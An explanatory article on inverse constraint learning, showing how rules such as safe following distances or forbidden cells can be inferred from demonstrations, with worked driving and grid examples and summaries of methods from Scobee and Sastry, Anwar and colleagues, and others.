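# Inverse constraint learning: inferring the rules people follow from what they do

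## What does it mean to learn a constraint rather than a reward?

Inverse constraint learning is a set of machine learning methods for inferring the rules someone obeys from their behaviour. The person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes is called the demonstrator. Researchers have applied these methods to areas such as automated driving and robot control, where a machine has to respect limits that nobody has written down in full. Many papers call the same task inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

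Suppose a driver joining a motorway could merge into a gap between two lorries and arrive a few seconds sooner, but lets both pass and merges well behind the second. This looks like a mistake to an observer who knows only that drivers want to arrive quickly. If driver after driver does the same, they seem to be following a rule about distance. The goal of arriving quickly doesn't include that rule, so the observer can find it only by noticing that the drivers passed up a faster option.

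Rules can be hard to write down because they depend on circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the right distance between cars, which shrinks in slow, dense traffic and fair weather and grows at high speed and in bad weather. Other rules are so obvious that nobody thinks to mention them. If a friend offered to make toast in your kitchen, you would never think to ask them not to break your plates. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that the owner of a household robot could easily forget to specify this rule, and would struggle to express it mathematically.

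### Rewards, costs and thresholds

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment (here, the positions and speeds of the cars), and an action is what the driver does next. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each available action in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, such as minus one for every second on the road. Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

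A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a threshold $\epsilon$. The task is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

In words: earn as much as possible on average, while keeping the average cost at or below the threshold.

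Suppose cutting in, meaning a merge that leaves less than two seconds to the car in front, costs 1, and any other merge costs 0. With a budget of $\epsilon = 0$, the driver may never cut in, because costs are never negative and any violation would raise the average above zero. This is a hard constraint, which no trajectory may break. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, one merge per trip and no discounting, the driver may cut in on one trip in twenty. This is a soft constraint, which limits the expected cost but allows single trajectories to exceed that limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, including one that allows some cost but requires every run, not just the average, to stay within the budget.

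To solve such a problem, algorithms commonly replace the reward by $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. The version in Kim and colleagues' paper starts with $\lambda$ at zero and finds the best policy for that value. It then raises $\lambda$ if the policy's cost is above the threshold, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below the threshold, and repeats. If drivers would have kept their distance anyway, $\lambda$ stays at zero and the rule doesn't change their behaviour. A $\lambda$ large enough to make drivers keep their distance on one road may be too small on another, where cutting in saves more time.

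### Running the problem backwards

The forward problem is to find the behaviour given the reward, the dynamics and the constraint. The inverse problem is to infer the constraint from the behaviour, with the reward and dynamics still known.

The learner receives a set of demonstrated trajectories and some access to the dynamics, which may be a set of equations, a simulator, or a model that the learner fits to the demonstrations, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). The learner also receives the nominal reward, which is the reward it assumes the demonstrator is pursuing, and usually a class of candidate constraints to choose from. It returns a constraint, either as a list of forbidden states and actions or as a cost function that scores every state-action pair.

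Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of the gap that the learner has to fill. A general-purpose model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the law and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits are missing from the general model, and both show in the driving. (The example also shows that "constraint" covers what a demonstrator cannot do as well as what a demonstrator may not do. Behaviour alone does not separate the two.)

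Scobee and Sastry's nominal reward can be a generic goal, such as reaching the destination in the least time, or the learner can estimate it from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. In an example of the second approach, they recorded people walking across an empty floor, estimated a reward from those walks, and then looked for what had changed once an obstacle was in the way.

Inferring a constraint from behavior relies on the assumption that the demonstrator obeys the constraint and otherwise pursues the reward reasonably well. If so, when the demonstrator passes up an action that would have earned more reward, that action was probably off limits. How probable this is depends on how much reward the demonstrator gave up.

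### Why the reward is usually taken as known

A driver who hangs back while merging may be in a hurry but obeying a rule about distance, which means a strong reward for speed and a constraint. The driver may instead be in no hurry and like open road, which means a different reward and no constraint. Both explanations predict exactly the same merge, so no amount of footage of that merge can show which is right. Liu and colleagues say most methods fix the reward in advance because, when the reward and constraint are both unknown, too many pairs of them explain the same demonstrations.

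Fixing the reward also has a drawback. A learner that assumes drivers care only about time will mistake a preference for open road for a prohibition. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*: some drivers are aggressive and others cautious, some take the shortest route and others the scenic one, but all face the same speed limits. Their method groups unlabelled trajectories by apparent preference and estimates a reward for each group and one set of constraints for everyone. It can attempt this because a rule that binds everyone should appear in every group, whereas a preference should not.

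That is a reasonable solution when the demonstrators differ, but it still needs a list of the features that people might care about. The standard assumption is still that the reward is known. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) make this assumption in their main method and treat an unknown reward as a separate case.

### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is to copy them. Behaviour cloning does this by training a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without modelling why the demonstrator chose it. Liu and colleagues name two weaknesses. First, a small error takes the learner into states that the demonstrator never visited, where its next error is likely to be larger. Second, a copied policy transfers badly to an environment with different dynamics. For example, a car that learned to merge by copying drivers on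 dry roads has not learned what to preserve when the road is wet.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains the observed behaviour. The idea goes back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000. The method is ambiguous because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it can explain any behaviour. Inverse constraint learning keeps the reward fixed and infers a constraint to explain the behaviour that the reward does not.

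Scobee and Sastry argue that learning a constraint, rather than folding it into the reward, can give a simpler description of behaviour. "Get there quickly, and never drive on the pavement" is short, but a single reward function that produced the same driving could be much more complicated. A learned constraint can also be reused. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, consider a car that must steer clear of the scene of an accident. The obligation holds wherever the car is going, so a learner that has isolated it can apply it to the next trip. They add that in safety-critical settings an explicit set of unsafe states is more useful than a softened penalty.

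### The loop, on a small grid

In most methods, the learner repeatedly plans the best behaviour under its current estimate of the constraint, compares that plan with the demonstrations, and revises the estimate. A grid of fifteen cells is enough to illustrate this.

```
3    .   o   o   o   .
2    .   o   X   o   .
1    S   o   X   o   G
     a   b   c   d   e
```

The demonstrator starts at a1 (S), wants to reach e1 (G), can move up, down or sideways, and loses one point per step. Only the demonstrator knows that cells c1 and c2 (X) are out of bounds. The learner sees only the demonstrator's eight-step route through the cells marked "o".

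The learner begins with no constraints. Its best plan runs straight along the bottom row in four steps, half as many as the demonstrator took. The demonstrator avoided only one cell on that plan, c1, so the learner forbids c1 and plans again. The best plans now take six steps, and all of them pass through c2, which the demonstrator also avoided, so the learner forbids c2 as well. In the third round, no plan takes fewer than eight steps. The demonstrator's detour is now as short as any allowed plan, so the learner needs no more constraints to explain it.

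Four more cells, a2, a3, e2 and e3, also never appear in the demonstration. Other eight-step routes run through them, so a learner designed to reproduce the demonstrator's exact path would forbid them too. Its constraint would be over-conservative, meaning that it rules out safe behaviour just because nobody demonstrated it. To reduce this risk, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, always choosing the one that accounts for the largest share of the discrepancy, and stop when the next would barely improve the fit.

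On larger problems the learner cannot tick off cells, and the comparison becomes a contest. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the revision step as training a classifier to tell the states that the learner's policy visits from those that the demonstrator visits. In Kim and colleagues' version the next constraint is

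$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\le i}\big(J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)-R(c).$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under a candidate constraint $c$, the $\pi_j$ are the learner's plans so far, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $T$ is the length of a run. The term $R(c)$ keeps the chosen constraint from changing too much between rounds. The formula picks the candidate under which the learner's plans have the highest cost relative to the demonstrator's policy. The learner then plans again, and its expected cost under the new constraint must be no higher than the demonstrator's.

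Kim and colleagues prove that if the true constraint is among the candidates, then given enough rounds, one of the constraints learned along the way yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and exceeds the demonstrator's true cost by as little as one likes. The theorem concerns behaviour on the demonstrated task. It cannot guarantee that the method finds the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrator never visits fit the evidence equally well.

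The loop also takes a lot of computation, because every round requires solving a whole planning problem. Zhang and colleagues object that a learner that plans by trial and error in the real environment may break the rule it is trying to find. This does no harm on the grid, but a learner on a motorway needs a simulator or a model.

### Weighted sums and written orderings

Inferring a constraint is one way to set a machine's priorities, but a designer can also choose them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver on the slip road has three options.

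| Option | Delay | Risk of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first space | none | 3 in 10,000 |
| Wait for the next space | 5 seconds | 2 in 10,000 |
| Wait until the road is clear | 60 seconds | 1 in 10,000 |

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. Shah and colleagues treat the weights as a person's preferences. If a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision weighs as much as 2 seconds of delay, the driver takes the first gap in traffic. If it weighs as much as 10 seconds, the driver waits for the next gap, and if it weighs as much as 100 seconds, the driver waits until the road is clear. With any of these weights, the driver would accept any added risk of collision to save enough time.

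A lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this as maximising the first objective, then maximising the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. Its example is Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, where obedience counts only once the safety of humans is settled. If safety ranks first, the driver waits the full minute, and would wait an hour for an even smaller gain in safety. Skalse and colleagues note that a constraint is different again. With a risk limit of 2 in 10,000, the driver waits five seconds and then goes, because safety beyond the limit brings no further reward.

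A hand-written ordering is a ranking of objectives or rules that a designer fixes in advance, such as Asimov's laws. The designer can publish and debate it, but has to foresee cases like the wet road and the plates. An inferred constraint can cover cases the designer would have forgotten, if the demonstrators happened to show them and the learner was right about what the demonstrators wanted. Does the written ordering or the inferred constraint match human priorities better?

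## How can a constraint be inferred from what someone did not do?

On the small grid, a single detour revealed the constraint because the demonstrator took a shortest permitted route. People are less consistent. A driver may take a longer road after missing a turn, so a learner that inferred a prohibition from every detour would soon rule out most of the map. The learner therefore needs some measure of how surprising a detour is.

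Chou, Berenson and Ozay's 2018 method treated passed-up rewards as evidence of a constraint, but it gave no principled way to pick the most likely constraint. Scobee and Sastry provided such a way a year later, using a probability model from inverse reinforcement learning.

### How likely is each route?

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the model to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They assumed that drivers usually prefer better routes but don't always take the best one. The probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

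$$P(\xi)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}(\xi).$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. $\mathbb{1}(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory is feasible and 0 if it isn't, so a trajectory that breaks a constraint has probability 0. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all feasible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ describes how careful the demonstrator is. At $\beta=0$ every feasible trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best one. With $\beta=1$, each extra point of reward makes a feasible trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

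The name "maximum entropy" refers to how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Many distributions over routes would match the average mileage, road types and turns in the drivers' records. The researchers chose the one that adds no further preferences, and it has this exponential form.

Suppose three roads lead from a village to a town, with rewards of −2 for road A, −3 for road B and −4 for road C. With $\beta=1$, the weights $e^{-2}$, $e^{-3}$ and $e^{-4}$ are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018, and they add up to $Z=0.203$. A driver who may use any road therefore takes A on 67% of trips, B on 24% and C on 9%. The learner watches ten trips, and the driver takes B every time. Without a constraint, that would happen about once in 1.3 million sets of ten trips.

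Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the formula describes real people, using GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They estimated a reward from some of the trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a prediction based only on expected travel time. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the travel-time prediction. The formula did better than the alternatives they tried, but it used a reward fitted to 22 features of the roads. A learner whose nominal reward is travel time starts from the weaker travel-time prediction.

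### Why the best explanation removes the most

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that makes the observed trips most probable. (This is also the most probable constraint, provided that all the candidates were equally plausible beforehand.) If the trips are independent, the likelihood of a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrations under a constraint $C$ is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\xi),$$

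where $Z(C)$ counts only the trajectories that $C$ permits, and the reward has absorbed $\beta$. The rewards are fixed, so the learner can change only which trajectories are feasible. If a constraint rules out even one demonstrated trip, one factor in the product becomes zero and so does the whole likelihood. Any other constraint leaves the product alone and makes $Z(C)$ smaller, which raises the likelihood. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes as much of $Z$ as possible without touching a demonstration.

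The share of $Z$ that a constraint removes is also the probability, $p$, that a demonstrator who didn't know of the constraint would have broken it on a given trip. Adding the constraint multiplies the likelihood by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}.$$

The learner can treat a road's absence from the records as evidence that the road is prohibited. This evidence is strong when people would often have taken the road if it were allowed, which makes $p$ large, and weak when hardly anyone would have taken it anyway.

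In the example, forbidding A removes 67% of the expected trips. That makes each trip by B about three times as likely, and ten of them together about 57,000 times as likely. Forbidding only C would remove 9% and multiply the likelihood of the ten trips by 2.6, so the learner forbids A first. Once A is forbidden, C accounts for 27% of the expected trips. Forbidding C as well multiplies the likelihood by only about 23, but this raises it to 1, the maximum for a probability.

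| Roads the driver may use | Chance that one trip uses B | Chance that ten trips all use B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| A and B | 27% | 1 in 500,000 |
| B and C | 73% | 1 in 23 |
| B only | 100% | certain |

The case against A is strong, while the case against C is much weaker because a driver free to use C would still make ten trips by B about 4% of the time. But the likelihood would also have risen if the learner had seen just one trip, or if C had been a hundred-mile detour that nobody would consider. Any prohibition that no demonstration breaks raises the likelihood at least a little. So, as Scobee and Sastry point out, if the learner may forbid any set of states and actions, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrations don't contain.

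The strength of the evidence also depends on the scale of the reward. Scobee and Sastry assume that the nominal reward already has the right scale, so they leave $\beta$ out of their later formulas. Suppose the roads carry penalties of 6, 9 and 12 points instead of 2, 3 and 4, which is the same as setting $\beta$ to 3. Forbidding A now multiplies the likelihood by about eleven trillion, and then forbidding C multiplies it by only 1.6. With $\beta=0$, forbidding A multiplies it by 58, and then forbidding C multiplies it by 1,024. If a learner underestimates how reliably drivers choose the better road, it will infer prohibitions on roads that the drivers avoided only because they were too long.

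### Limiting what the learner may forbid

Scobee and Sastry consider several ways to stop the learner from forbidding everything. Someone who knows the system could list plausible constraints, and the learner would choose only from that list. Or the learner could subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set, as Liu and colleagues describe the method in their survey. With a penalty, though, the learner has a very large number of constraint sets to compare. The 81 cells of a 9-by-9 grid alone allow about $2.4\times10^{24}$ sets of forbidden cells.

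The algorithm in the paper instead considers only the simplest constraints and adds them one at a time. A state constraint rules out a single state, such as one particular bridge. An action constraint rules out one action everywhere, such as a U-turn. A feature constraint rules out every state and action with some property, such as all toll roads. Scobee (2020) notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that feature constraints carry over to new places with the same features. For example, a learner that infers that drivers avoid tolls can apply this to a toll road that no demonstration came near.

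Because $p$ means the same thing for a bridge, a U-turn and a toll, the learner can rank all the candidates on one scale. To calculate $p$, the learner needs the share of expected trajectories that would break each candidate at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm calculates something similar, the expected number of visits. It works backwards from the end of the trip to find how likely each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to count the expected visits. Scobee and Sastry changed the forward pass so that a trajectory that crosses the same bridge three times counts once. In their method, if a new constraint leaves a state with no permitted action, the learner also forbids the actions that lead there, and repeats this until no dead ends remain.

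In every round, the learner discards the candidates that a demonstration breaks and adds the remaining one with the largest $p$. It then recalculates $p$ for the others, counting only trajectories that are still feasible. This algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning further ahead, and it can go wrong when candidates overlap. Suppose 46% of expected trips use a town's north gate, another 46% use its south gate, and 48% cross the market square, half of them from each gate. The learner forbids the square first and then one gate, which removes 70% of the trips. Forbidding the two gates would have removed 92%. In the third round, the learner forbids the other gate too, which makes the ban on the square redundant because every trip across the square uses one of the gates.

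Choosing a few sets that together cover as much as possible is a well-studied problem called maximum coverage. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, showed that greedy selection always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Scobee and Sastry carry the result over to constraints. After $i$ rounds, their algorithm has removed at least

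$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would have removed. That is 75% after two rounds and 70% after three, falling towards 63%. The guarantee is about how much probability the learner removes, so it holds just as well when the constraints it picks are false.

### When to stop

The learner also has to decide when another constraint is no longer worth adding. Scobee and Sastry base this on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities $Q$ fits the observed frequencies $P$:

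$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{\xi}P(\xi)\ln\frac{P(\xi)}{Q(\xi)}.$$

The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and grows when the prediction gave a low probability to things that often happened. In the three-route example, every observed trip uses B, so the divergence is $\ln(1/Q(B))$. It starts at 1.41, drops to 0.31 when the learner forbids A, and reaches zero when the learner also forbids C. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would lower the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold.

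Scobee and Sastry prefer this to a rule based on the likelihood because the likelihood of a set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, even if each trip is as probable as before. The drawback is that, for any constraint the demonstrations respect, the fall in divergence is $\ln(1/(1-p))$, which doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Their threshold of 0.1 admits a constraint if the trajectories it would rule out have a total probability of more than about 9.5% under the learner's current model. A ban on route C easily meets that threshold, so the learner in the example would forbid C. It would do the same after a single trip by B, when there is next to no evidence against C, and more demonstrations would change the result only if one of them used C.

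### Tests on a grid and on a floor

In Scobee and Sastry's main test, simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. They could step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and their reward was minus the distance travelled. Certain cells produced a feature, labelled green or blue. The learner used 100 demonstrations to infer six constraints, all consistent with the true ones. It selected a feature first, then an action, then four cells.

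The method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the right-hand corner would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. Missing the ban does no harm on this task, but a robot that used the learned constraints to travel from right to left could break the rule without any warning.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, using ten new sets of demonstrations for each setting. They counted false positives, meaning learned constraints that the true environment didn't have. Lower thresholds produced more of these, because the learner then accepted prohibitions on things that few agents would have done anyway. More demonstrations produced fewer, as one would expect if the extra trajectories pass through more cells and so rule them out as constraints. With fewer than ten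 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner could match the observed behaviour almost perfectly even though many of its constraints were false.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) met a similar problem with an extended version of the method, also using 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid. The first three constraints raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was correct, but the sixth wrongly ruled out a harmless cell at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

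These grid tests favor the method because the simulated agents chose their actions using the same kind of formula that the learner assumes. The tests therefore can't show what happens when demonstrators behave differently.

Scobee and Sastry inferred constraints from the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle to a fixed goal. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide, and the only constraints the learner could infer were forbidden squares. It correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every square of the obstacle, but with the marked squares forbidden, people were already unlikely to enter the rest. It also forbade three squares where there was no obstacle.

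In his dissertation, Scobee compared predictions made with the true obstacle to predictions made with the learned squares. The learned squares predicted the walkers' paths better because they moved more of the expected traffic to the left of the obstacle. He suspects that some bias missing from the model influenced the walkers. They seem to have favoured the left for reasons unrelated to the obstacle, and the learner could represent this only by closing off part of the floor. It therefore represented a preference as a prohibition, and a robot that obeyed the three squares would avoid usable floor. A better threshold would not reliably fix this, since the false squares did improve the fit.

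### Chance and broken rules

The formula for the probability of a trajectory is exact only if every action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise people can choose their actions but not the trajectory that results. Suppose a driver can take route B, with its reward of −3, or a road over a lifting bridge. The bridge road has a reward of −1 if the bridge is down and −9 if it is up, and each happens half the time. Its average reward is −5, so a sensible driver would usually take B. But a model that weights whole trajectories gives most of its probability to crossing when the bridge is down, and it predicts that drivers will choose the bridge road 79% of the time. When they don't, the learner infers that the bridge is off limits, although the drivers avoided it only because its average reward is lower.

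Scobee and Sastry suggest that their method is still a fair approximation where chance has little effect on behaviour. McPherson and colleagues replace the formula with one in which the demonstrator weighs the average result of each action, given what is known at the time. For the bridge, this new formula predicts that drivers take that road 12% of the time, so it is no longer very surprising that they avoid it.

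A single violation of a constraint also prevents the method from inferring that constraint. Suppose nine of the ten trips from the village had gone by B and one by A. If A were open to everyone, about one in 2,700 sets of ten trips would include one or no trips by A, so there is still good reason to think that drivers avoid it. But forbidding A would make the one observed trip by A impossible and the likelihood zero. The only other candidate is C, and forbidding it lowers the KL divergence by 0.094, just short of the 0.1 threshold, so the learner returns no constraint.

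Scobee writes that the method in effect requires someone to label which demonstrations respect the constraints and discard the rest. That may be easy when a violation ends in a visible crash. But with a rule such as keeping two seconds behind the car in front, whoever sorts the trips must already know the rule that the learner is supposed to find. Scobee hoped that later methods would learn from unsorted demonstrations, but McPherson and colleagues' version still rejects any constraint that a demonstrator's choices break.

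## How does inference work with continuous states, chance, and rules kept only on average?

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm works through a finite list of things that might be forbidden, such as bridges, U-turns and toll roads. It assumes that every action has one possible outcome and that demonstrators never break the rule. On a real motorway, speeds and distances can take any value, other drivers are unpredictable, and most people occasionally cut in.

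### Continuous states

One way to handle continuous states is to divide them into cells and treat the result as a grid. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, did this for a simulated pendulum with a motor at its base. They divided the two parts of its state, angle and speed of rotation, into ten ranges each, which gave 100 regions that might be off limits.

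On an ordinary grid, an agent can step to any neighbouring cell, but a pendulum swinging fast to the left can't move to the cell on its right. Stocking and colleagues therefore tabulated, for each cell and motor setting, where a pendulum starting at the cell's centre would be after a fixed time. They also recorded which candidate constraints it crossed on the way, because otherwise a fast pendulum could jump over a forbidden region in a single step. The table is approximate, since a pendulum starting near the edge of a cell may follow a different path. They still report accurate results for this pendulum and for one with four state variables that models how people stand. They hope to use the method to find the joint movements that people with back pain can't make.

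But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten ranges per variable, two variables give 100 cells and four give 10,000. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that researchers often use for tests, has 18 state variables and would need $10^{18}$ cells.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Multiplying these numbers along a trajectory $\xi$ gives $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$, which takes the place of the 1 or 0 for feasibility in Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. Because $\zeta_\theta$ changes smoothly, the learner no longer has to try candidates one by one. It can adjust all the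 weights a little at a time in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\xi_j).$$

The $\xi_i$ are the $N$ demonstrations, and the $\hat\xi_j$ are $M$ trajectories sampled from the learner's policy under the current constraint. The first term raises $\zeta$ along the demonstrations, and the second lowers it along the sampled trajectories.

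In the earlier example of three roads from the village, A has the highest reward but the driver always uses B. A learner that starts by permitting everything samples A on 67% of trips, B on 24% and C on 9%. The first update lowers $\log\zeta$ by 0.67 on A and 0.09 on C, and raises it by 0.76 on B, each multiplied by the step size. As $\zeta$ falls on A, the learner samples C more often, up to 27% of trips, so the updates lower $\log\zeta$ on C by more. If nothing limited these updates, the learner would end up forbidding C as well.

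To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to $1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)$, summed over the demonstrations and the samples. The penalty is smallest when the network permits everything, so it favours small constraints.

Getting samples takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to train a policy first. Anwar and colleagues save time with importance sampling, reusing old samples with corrected weights. If the network's output for a state and action was 0.8 when the learner drew the sample and is 0.2 now, that step counts for a quarter as much. This works only while the old and new policies are similar, so the learner stops reusing samples when its estimate of the KL divergence between the policies passes a limit. In tests on HalfCheetah, both the weights and the limit were important.

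### Giving the constraint to another robot

In the main tests, HalfCheetah and a legged robot called Ant earned reward for covering distance. Both move backwards more easily, but the true constraint forbade going more than three units behind the start. The learner's policy did as well as the demonstrator on both robots. In another test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned points for reaching certain tiles. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile to collect points, but with the learned constraint it completed laps as the demonstrator did.

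An imitation method adapted to learn constraints did equally well on these tasks, so the results don't show that the learner had found the right rule. Anwar and colleagues therefore applied the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots: an Ant with two disabled legs, and Point, which earned reward for moving in a circle. With Anwar and colleagues' constraint, both robots did as well as a demonstrator given the true rule. With the imitation method's constraint, they never broke the rule, but they earned even less reward than robots trained to ignore the rule, probably because the constraint forbade too much.

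The transfer to Point was easier than it sounds. Point has no legs, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint network using only Ant's position on the floor. This supplied a large part of the answer, namely that the rule was about position. On a real task, someone would have to know which variables matter.

### Chance

Anwar and colleagues still use the formula that weights whole trajectories, which misjudged the road over the lifting bridge. It gives a trip a weight of $e^{-1}$ if the bridge is down and $e^{-9}$ if it is up. It therefore predicts that only about one in 3,000 drivers who take this road will find the bridge up, although it is up half the time. In effect, the formula treats drivers as though they could choose the position of the bridge as well as the road.

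The correction by McPherson and colleagues rests on causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the sum covers only permitted actions. $Q$ is the value of an action and $V$ is the value of a state, and the learner calculates both by working backwards from the end of the trip. The important change is that the learner averages over chance before it takes the exponential. The bridge road then keeps its true average of −5. The trajectory formula takes the exponential first, so the good outcome dominates and the bridge road has an effective value of about −1.7, which is better than the −3 for road B.

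Chance also makes some hard constraints impossible to keep. On McPherson and colleagues' test grid, every move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction, so an agent next to a forbidden cell might enter it by accident. Their method therefore forbids an action only if its chance of leading to the forbidden state is above some tolerance. The learner sets this tolerance as low as the demonstrations allow while leaving every neighbouring state at least one permitted action.

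In principle, the tolerance shows how much risk the demonstrator accepts. But it has to cover the largest risk taken in any demonstration, so one reckless move is enough to raise it. McPherson and colleagues also fixed the tolerance at 25% throughout their test, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method can estimate it.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues extend the idea to continuous states and unknown dynamics in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes. Their learner instead maximises reward plus a weighted amount of causal entropy, while matching the demonstrator's average on a set of features, such as time spent close to another car. Each feature has a penalty weight,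 which rises if the learner's policy has more of the feature than the demonstrations do and falls, though never below zero, if it has less. The learned penalty for an action is the sum of its features multiplied by their penalty weights. A neural network can supply the features, so nobody has to list them.

Baert and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and broke the constraint slightly more often, while methods based on the trajectory formula failed.

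The results depend heavily on the weight given to entropy, though. On a simulated swimming robot, the learned policy broke the true constraint on 0.2% of time steps with a weight of 0.0001. The rate was 33% with a weight ten times smaller and 12% with a weight ten times larger. Someone who didn't already know the constraint couldn't measure these rates, and so couldn't use them to choose the weight.

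### Rules kept on average

Allowing for accidents is different from allowing a demonstrator to break the rule on purpose occasionally. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2023) handles the second case by learning a soft constraint, a cost whose expected total stays at or below a threshold.

Suppose a driver takes road A on one trip in ten and road B on the other nine. A method that infers hard constraints can't forbid A, because the driver sometimes uses it. But a limit on average cost explains the trips exactly. If A has a cost of 1, B has a cost of 0 and the limit is 0.1 per trip, the best policy uses A on one trip in ten.

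Gaurav and colleagues' procedure alternates between two steps. In the first, the learner finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is within the threshold $\epsilon$, and adds it to a collection $\Pi$. In the second, it chooses a new cost function:

$$c=\arg\max_{c'}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi,c')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c')\le\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is again the expected total cost and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's policy. This raises the cost of the cheapest policy in the collection as far as possible while keeping the demonstrator within budget. Policies that earn more than the demonstrator become too costly one after another, until the learner's best policy behaves just like the demonstrator's.

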